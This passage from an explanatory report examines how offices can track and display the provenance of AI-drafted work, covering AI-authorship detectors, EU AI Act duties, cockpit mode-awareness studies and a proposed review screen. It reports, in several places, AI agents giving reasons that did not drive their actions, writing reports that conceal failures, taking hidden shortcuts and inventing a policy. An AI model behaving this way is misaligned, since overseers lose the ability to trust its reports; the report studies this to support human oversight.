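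The agent's report is still useful. A log can show that the agent opened the invoice twice but not why, and the agent may be able to explain that the scan was hard to read. The manager can also compare the report with the log. If the agent reports that it checked the amount against the policy but the log shows no successful attempt to open the policy, the manager knows which step to investigate. A match is weaker evidence, since opening a file does not prove that the agent used its contents.

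### Detecting AI work that nobody recorded

A log covers only the programs that write to it. If the New Jersey intern used ChatGPT through an ordinary website, even a complete log of the court's own software would have contained only the pasted text. In such cases, an overseer can only guess the work's origin from how it looks.

For *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb trained a program to recognise five coding agents from 33,580 of their pull requests. It used 41 features, such as the length of commit messages and how evenly a change was spread across files. It achieved an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of the program's answers that are right, with recall, the share of real cases it finds:

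*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The paper presents this as a way to detect undisclosed AI use, but agents wrote every pull request in the test, and the program only had to decide which of five agents wrote each one. The score is also weighted toward OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests. If each agent counts equally, the average is about 89%. The program identified only 57% of the pull requests by Claude Code, which is the hardest of the five to identify without its tag because it works under the developer's own account.

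AgenTag, Ghaleb's later system, addresses the harder problem of separating AI work from human work. It adds 6,618 pull requests listed as human, and it removes tags, links and product names before analysing the text so that it has to rely on style. On samples with equal numbers of AI and human pull requests, it achieved an F1 of 0.85 from titles and descriptions alone and 0.89 when it also used commit messages, code and other features. Code was the weakest clue, and the agents differed more in how they described a change than in how they programmed it.

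Part of that success could have come from differences between projects, because the human examples came from more popular ones. Ghaleb therefore ran a stricter test on 810 projects that contained both human and AI work, training on some projects and testing on others. The F1 score from titles and descriptions fell to 0.81, so most of the signal seems to come from authorship.

He also searched the "human" pull requests for explicit signs of AI, such as a tag naming an agent, and found them in 334 (5.0%). This is a minimum, because the search would miss any pull request from which the developer had removed every sign.

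### What a flag means when hidden AI use is rare

A detector with an F1 of 0.85 on a balanced sample may be right about more or less than 85% of its flags in practice. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, an F1 of 0.85 means that it flags 85% of AI work and 15% of human work, and an F1 of 0.89 means 89% and 11%. The table shows what would happen under this simplifying assumption with 10,000 pull requests submitted as human work.

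| Share that an AI really wrote | Detector | AI work flagged | Human work flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | F1 of 0.85 | 4,250 | 750 | 85% |
| 5% | F1 of 0.85 | 425 | 1,425 | 23% |
| 5% | F1 of 0.89 | 445 | 1,045 | 30% |
| 1% | F1 of 0.85 | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 1% | F1 of 0.89 | 89 | 1,089 | 8% |

If 5% of the pull requests are undisclosed AI work, the text-only detector wrongly flags more than three human pull requests for each AI one it catches. The better detector's extra data helps only a little, because there are so many more human pull requests to flag by mistake.

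AgenTag's real false-alarm rate may be lower than 15%. Working from the text alone, it rated 693 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests (10.5%) as more likely than not to be AI work, and some of them were. A worse problem is that it missed roughly 60% of the known cases of AI use under a human account. In all, 334 pull requests carried an explicit sign of AI, but only about 130 of those were among the 693 (18.8% of them). AgenTag did much better on work that agents had submitted openly.

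This comparison may be unfair to AgenTag. Its training data listed such pull requests as human, which would have taught it to classify similar ones as human. A developer may also have used an agent for the code and written the description personally. But overseers most need a detector in this situation, and a clean result gave little assurance. About 3.4% of the pull requests that AgenTag did not flag still carried an explicit sign of AI, compared with 5.0% overall.

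A flag therefore justifies asking the author a question, but not punishing anyone. The phrases that ICML hid in its PDFs were much stronger evidence, because a reviewer would almost never write them by chance. When half or more of the work comes from AI, most flags would be right, but the overseer would already have good reason to check for AI errors.

Detectors also go out of date. When Ghaleb trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of the agents' pull requests and tested it on the rest, it became worse at recognising the rarer agents, even though all the data spanned only about seven months. He adds that a developer could evade detection by telling the agent to write in a plain, human style.

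### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some records compulsory. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from *deployers*, which use them in their work. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed several of the Act's duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* list the new dates.

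| Duty | Who has it | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI output | Providers of systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI output | Providers of systems launched earlier | 2 December 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some published text | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
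| Logging and human oversight for stand-alone high-risk systems | Mainly providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and human oversight for high-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty is now fully in force, and Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The logging and human oversight duties, which are the most relevant to an overseer's needs, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

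Those two duties cover only high-risk systems, such as some used in employment, education and law enforcement. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies identify risks and monitor how the system works. Only logs from systems used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must identify the people who checked a result. At least two people must normally confirm such a match before anyone acts on it.

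The oversight rules require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. These people must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements help someone who knows they are overseeing an AI, but they do much less for a manager further down the pipeline who approves a letter without knowing that an AI drafted it.

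The rule on dealing with an AI comes closer to addressing that manager's problem. In guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, the European Commission (2026) interprets the rule as requiring AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. They should also identify themselves to the person instructing them at key steps such as authorisation and validation, including when they rely on another AI's output. "Sam", the support agent that invented a policy for Cursor, would have had to reveal that it was an AI. But the rule covers only direct contact with the system, so it does not apply when an employee passes on an AI's answer to someone else.

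The marking duty has similar gaps. According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers do not have to mark source code, messages sent only between machines, or intermediate steps such as an AI's reasoning. In some production workflows, they need to mark only the final output. AI translations count as "standard editing" and need no mark either, so the translators in the earlier experiments could not have relied on one. Under the guidelines, providers also need not keep a full history of the content. A mark can therefore comply with the law and still show only that an AI was involved somewhere. The Code of Practice encourages but does not require companies to add the name of the system, the time and the kind of edit.

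### The exemption for text that a person has reviewed

The labelling duty for text covers AI-written material published to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the justice system. Internal documents do not count as published, so a draft that passes from an intern to a judge would need no label, even in an EU court.

Published text is also exempt if it meets two conditions. Someone must have reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or organisation must take editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard for the review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI review the text is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the human has approved the text.

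There is a good argument for this exemption. Readers mainly want to know whether they can rely on a text, and a competent review is better evidence of that than who or what wrote the first draft. Experiments on disclosure suggest that a label could also make readers distrust work that somebody had checked carefully. The publisher must also disclose who is responsible, so readers know whom to ask about an error.

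The weakness is that the publisher judges whether its own review was good enough, and nobody has to keep evidence of it. The European Commission's Code requires publishers that lack established editorial procedures to have a review policy, but explicitly does not require them to document each review. Suppose a listed company publishes a sustainability report that an AI wrote and its compliance staff reviewed. An analyst who later uses the figures sees no label, and the report looks the same as one that people wrote or one that an AI wrote and the staff only skimmed.

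This exemption does not affect the provider's machine-readable mark, so the report may still contain a watermark. But editing can weaken the watermark, and the analyst would have to think to look for it. The Code also allows providers to limit access to their watermark detectors for free-form text to verified experts, because the results are less reliable.

In the earlier worked example, 1,000 AI drafts contain 80 fabrications and 10 slips. A reviewer who checks them for fabrications leaves 8 fabrications and 9 slips. A reviewer who checks 1,000 human drafts for slips leaves 9 fabrications and 8 slips. After each pile has had the right check, the two are almost identical, so a label saying which one an AI wrote would be nearly useless to the next reader.

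If the first reviewer instead checks the AI drafts for slips, 72 fabrications remain. The next reader would then benefit greatly from knowing either that an AI wrote the drafts or that nobody had looked for fabrications. The exemption removes the first, and the Code does not require anyone to record the second. A publisher can still record it in a line like the one for Brandt's check of the repair cost, and send it out with the text.

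## Showing provenance to the person who must decide

A manager may approve a letter without noticing that an AI drafted it and that nobody has looked up its sources, even if the office has a complete record of both facts. People can miss such information even when it is in plain view. On the Royal Majesty, the letters "SOL" and "DR" stayed on the receiver's screen for the whole voyage, and no officer noticed them. An eye-tracking study of airline pilots shows how often people overlook such information when watching for it is part of their job.

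### Where twenty airline pilots looked

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the study in 2007. Mumaw (2000) described the set-up in *What's it doing now?*, just after the team had finished collecting data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles. All of them flew only that type in their jobs. An experimenter acted as the second pilot, and an eye tracker recorded where each participant looked.

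When a mode changes, a green box surrounds its abbreviation on the main flight screen for ten seconds. The team counted how often a pilot failed to look at a new mode within 20 seconds. A review of pilot monitoring by NASA gives the figures from the project's original report:

| Kind of mode change | Share the pilot did not look at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the new mode | 34% |
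| The automation changed mode, and the pilot could expect it | 31% |
| The automation changed mode, and the pilot had less reason to expect it | 40% |

Pilots did not look at a third of the changes they had made themselves. The layout is one likely reason, since Mumaw had already raised the concern that pilots select modes on one panel and have to confirm them on another.

Looking at the display did not help much either. Three times in each flight, the researchers made it show the wrong mode for that phase and left it there for several minutes. Pilots looked at the wrong mode on 31 of these occasions but said it was wrong only once.

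The researchers also arranged for the aircraft to cruise in a mode that would not start the descent automatically. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the mode display and done nothing. Mumaw and Billman say in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that these nine may not have registered the mode or may not have known what it would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

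A spoken confirmation is not good evidence of attention either. The NASA review also describes a 2006 study by Bjorklund and colleagues, in which six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice. Their procedures required them to look at each mode change and then call it out. In 114 of their 146 call-outs, the pilot who spoke had not yet looked at the mode display. An office that asks reviewers to tick "I have read the history of this draft" should expect some of them to tick the box before reading the history.

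These figures do not show exactly how many changes the pilots were unaware of, because a pilot may notice a change out of the corner of an eye, and eye trackers sometimes lose the signal. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers as saying that 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes "go undetected". If that figure comes from the same experiment, as seems likely from the numbers, the statement goes beyond what the eye tracker measured.

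Still, the rate is high enough to matter. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier draft-review example had perfect labels but overlooked 35% of them and assumed a person had written those drafts. They would miss about 29 errors per 1,000 drafts, instead of the 17 they would miss if they read every label. They would miss fewer errors with labels that were wrong 10% of the time, if they always read them.

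### Signals that are harder to miss

People may notice a marked change more reliably than a small label that never changes, but they can still miss it. The 747 pilots overlooked changes that the green box marked, though the study does not show how many they would have overlooked without it. Rosenkrans also mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change as it normally would, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed well off their intended path.

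US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, summarised by Rosenkrans, recommends boxing and flashing the indicator for about ten seconds when a waiting mode becomes active. Flashing may help, but other studies suggest using a different kind of signal, such as vibration. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment by Sklar and Sarter with 21 flight instructors. Those who had only visual cues noticed 83% of the automation's changes. Those who wore a vibrating device on the wrist noticed nearly all of them, and in one case responded in about two seconds instead of five. Each group had only about seven people, and those wearing the device sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm.

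*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of alerting controllers who were busy with another task. Colour, even when animated, attracted attention less well than movement. Controllers missed no alerts that used a pulsating box, concentric circles or a change in background opacity, but they found the circles and the background change intrusive.

A document reviewer rarely needs an alarm, because the draft normally stays the same while they read it. An alarm makes sense if an AI edits the draft after a colleague has checked it. The reviewer may already have read the colleague's "checked" note and has no reason to look at it again. A message that interrupts the approval would be hard to miss, and the office would rarely need it.

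For everything else, the position of the information probably matters more than its colour. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions (2009)*, an analysis of 35 simulator studies, found that pilots' chances of missing a rare event depended heavily on where it appeared and whether they expected it. A reviewer who assumes that a colleague wrote the draft does not expect a notice that an AI wrote it, and a notice in a side panel is also outside the reviewer's main view.

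The wording can help as well. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, and pilots have to remember what each one does. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a new system with only seven, whose display would describe what the aircraft was doing in words such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Such a display would have helped the nine pilots who looked at the mode and did nothing, if they did nothing because they did not know what it meant. The equivalent for a draft would be to replace "AI-assisted" with "nobody has looked up these sources".

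### What experiments on agent transparency add

Researchers who study people working with robots have asked more broadly how much an AI agent should show about itself. Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a three-level model that corresponds to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. At level 1 the agent shows its goals and intentions, at level 2 its reasoning, and at level 3 what it expects to happen. For an AI that drafts letters, level 1 might be "reply to this claim", level 2 "the policy excludes flood damage", and level 3 "the customer is likely to appeal".

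Much of the testing has involved people in charge of several uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) studied how an agent's transparency affected performance, trust and workload when participants directed a mixed group of these vehicles to complete missions. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that transparency can bring benefits without increasing workload, which is a concern because people may have too much to read. Showing the agent's uncertainty as well did not increase the operators' trust any further.

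The result on workload is encouraging, but it may not hold for documents. An operator can take in a vehicle's plan at a glance when it is shown as a route on a map. The reasoning behind a ten-page draft is more text for the reviewer to read on top of the draft itself.

The model also assumes that the operator knows the agent is there. Its three levels describe what the agent is doing and why, but not who or what did the earlier work or whether anyone has checked it. A reviewer could have a full explanation of the AI's reasoning for the letter and still not know that a second AI had supplied the figures.

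Level 2 is also less reliable when the agent is a language model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that such agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. The screen should therefore draw on the log rather than the agent's own account. Researchers can still use the method of the vehicle experiments, varying the amount of information and measuring both how well people decide and how hard they have to work.

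### Five ways to mark a draft

Designers have several options for showing a draft's history, and most of them can be combined.

| Design | What the reviewer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One label on the whole draft | An AI was involved | Gives no hint of where, or what to do about it |
| Marks on the AI-written passages | Which passages an AI wrote | Later editing blurs the boundaries |
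| A timeline of steps | Who or what did each step, and when | Takes a long time to read |
| A handoff note | What somebody has checked and what nobody has | Depends on an accurate record of checks |
| A prompt that names a check | What to do next | Misleads if the rule behind it is out of date |

Researchers have tested the single label more than any other way of showing provenance, with mixed results. It is easy to add, and it is enough when an AI wrote the whole draft and the reviewer already knows how that AI tends to fail.

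Marking individual passages should save a reviewer time when an AI wrote two paragraphs out of 30. The authorship experiments labelled whole pieces of work, so they did not test this. The marks could also mislead the reviewer if a colleague copies an invented figure from a marked paragraph into an unmarked one.

A full timeline is most useful to somebody investigating a problem. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society report, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary tasks, such as calculating a statistic or drawing a plot. The team examines the agents' outputs, traces and logs afterwards rather than watching them work. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task but had taken a shortcut, used misaligned data or relied on a flawed reference. The team could not see this in the finished result and found it only by looking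 more closely.

This is good evidence that the history of a piece of work can matter, but these researchers examine agents for a living, and a manager with two minutes per letter cannot do the same. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the records of an agent's work are long, dense and scattered, and that they build up faster than people can review them. A timeline should therefore be available to the manager but should not be the first thing on the screen.

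A handoff note is shorter because it leaves out most of what happened. Its most valuable line is the one about what nobody has checked, which colleagues often leave out when they pass on work. "Nobody has checked the sources" is harder to overlook than an empty space after "sources checked by", which is as easy to miss as an absent glideslope symbol. The software should fill in this line from the record of checks, not from the agent's own report.

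A prompt requires the least of the reviewer, who can follow it without knowing anything about AI. But a reviewer who has only been told to look up the sources may do that and check nothing else. The office also has to update the prompt whenever a new model makes different errors.

### Too many labels, or too few

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when agents keep asking for permission and users stop paying attention to what they are approving. People may similarly stop paying attention to a label that appears on most of the work, even though they don't have to click on it.

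Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to solve this, since the NASA review concludes that pilots cannot sustain their attention throughout a period of duty and that urging them to stay vigilant will not work. The office can instead interrupt reviewers less often. If AI writes 600 of every 1,000 drafts, a warning on every AI-written draft will appear 600 times. If only 40 drafts change after somebody has checked them, a warning reserved for those drafts would appear 40 times, and each one would mean that a check the reviewer was relying on no longer covered the whole text.

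If only some AI drafts are labelled, readers may assume that the unlabelled ones are human work, and so safer than they are. In the worked example, suppose that half of the 600 AI drafts have no label. The unlabelled pile then contains 300 AI drafts and 400 human ones, and 28 of these 700 (4%) contain a fabrication. That is slightly below the 5.2% for the office as a whole, so readers can reasonably worry a little less about unlabelled drafts, but those who assume the drafts are all human work will expect only 1%.

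This situation is realistic in software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects, of which 118 had a policy on AI. About 60 of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use. In the other 940 or so projects, reviewers can infer very little about who wrote the code from the lack of a label.

The remedy is to label every draft, with "origin unknown" as one of the options. The office then has to decide how to check drafts with that label. In the unlabelled pile above, slips outnumber fabrications 35 to 28, so the reviewer should look for slips if all errors do equal harm. Looking for fabrications is better if one fabrication does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a slip (35 ÷ 28 = 1.25), which is probably true in most offices.

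The office should use a "human" label only when a record supports it, because that label reduced editing in the experiment on research abstracts.

### What reviewers ask for and what they do

The survey by Rahman and colleagues gives some idea of what reviewers want to see. Its 239 respondents, from 31 countries, answered the same questions about changes written by people and by AI.

| Answer | For human-written changes | For AI-written changes |
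|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if they were still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review if it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also relied less on test coverage when an AI had written the code. Their answers about ownership suggest that reviewers want the name of a person who can answer questions, which an "AI" label alone does not provide. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate what an AI has claimed from what a person has verified, as a handoff note would.

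These reports describe what people think they do, but other evidence suggests that they often take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another study they cite, people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, which is especially dangerous with a draft whose citations may be invented.

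*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects, studied up to June 2026, were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for accounts that submit automated work in bulk. This is what one would expect if the amount of code were growing faster than people's time to read it, but it does not prove that people understand less of the code. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say, and long, repetitive files contain many lines that need no comment.

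Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to find out whether people still understand the work they approve. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help. At least one person would have to understand each important aspect. The team would need to understand the design and process thoroughly and know the results well, but it would not need to understand the model's inner workings better than the rest of the field does. If the team failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until the team had corrected the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

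Nobody has shown that such audits work, but there is some reason to expect that they would change behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred to automation less. An auditor who added questions about provenance could also learn whether a display was informing approvers. If an approver cannot say which parts an AI wrote or what nobody has checked, either the screen did not show this information or the approver did not absorb it.

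A good screen cannot make up for a lack of time or authority. A manager who must approve 200 letters a day will not look up the sources, however prominent the reminder on the screen. Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. They also argue that the companies that build and deploy agents have to provide these conditions, because users otherwise take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

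### A screen for the draft-review office

Suppose the office in the worked example has accurate records and wants to show them to its reviewers. An AI wrote most of a draft, an employee called Haddad wrote the rest, and a colleague called Meyer checked the dates. The AI then shortened one part. The reviewer might see this:

```
CHECK FIRST    Look up all 6 sources. Nobody has done this.
CHANGED        An AI shortened part 3 after Meyer's check.  [see change]

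Written by     AI: parts 1 and 3       Haddad: part 2
Checked        Dates, by Meyer, before the change to part 3
Ask            Haddad
               [full history]

Source 1 of 6  Quotation found on page: ____

               [approve]      [send back]
```

The software uses the record to choose the top line. If an AI wrote most of the draft or its origin is unknown, the line tells the reviewer to look up sources. If a person wrote it, the line tells them to look for slips. The reviewer sees the right instruction even if they never notice who or what wrote the draft, so missing the label does less damage. The "changed" line appears only when something has changed since the last check, and the reviewer has to open the change before approving the draft.

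The screen requires a page number because ticking a box without looking is too easy. A reviewer could still invent the numbers or ask a chatbot for them, so the office should occasionally pick an approved draft and ask the reviewer to find the quotations again. The office would also have to allow time for filling in six page numbers.

Some of these choices have more evidence behind them than others:

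| Choice | Evidence | How directly it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Say that an AI wrote the draft | It helped programmers repair Copilot's code but had no detectable effect on 385 people judging code revisions | Direct, but mixed |
| Put the check beside the approval button | Pilots overlooked about a third of mode changes on a separate display | Indirect, from cockpits |
| Interrupt the reviewer when a checked draft changes | Stronger signals worked better in studies of pilots and air traffic controllers | Indirect |
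| Ask for a page number instead of a tick | Most of the call-outs that Bjorklund and colleagues recorded came before the pilot had looked | Indirect |
| Name a person to ask | Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues cared about ownership | Stated preference only |
| Keep the full history behind a link | Fieldwork by Passi and Singh and the argument by Mitchell and colleagues about volume | Qualitative |
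| Name the check to make | The worked example | Arithmetic with invented numbers |
| Treat "origin unknown" as a separate case | The worked example | Arithmetic with invented numbers |

The prompt is the most important feature of this screen, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared such a prompt with a plain "AI" label. The office could run this comparison itself by giving each version to half of its reviewers and planting slips and fabrications in some of the drafts. It should count how many of each type reviewers catch, because the prompt could help them find more invented sources while making them miss more wrong dates. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes AI models.
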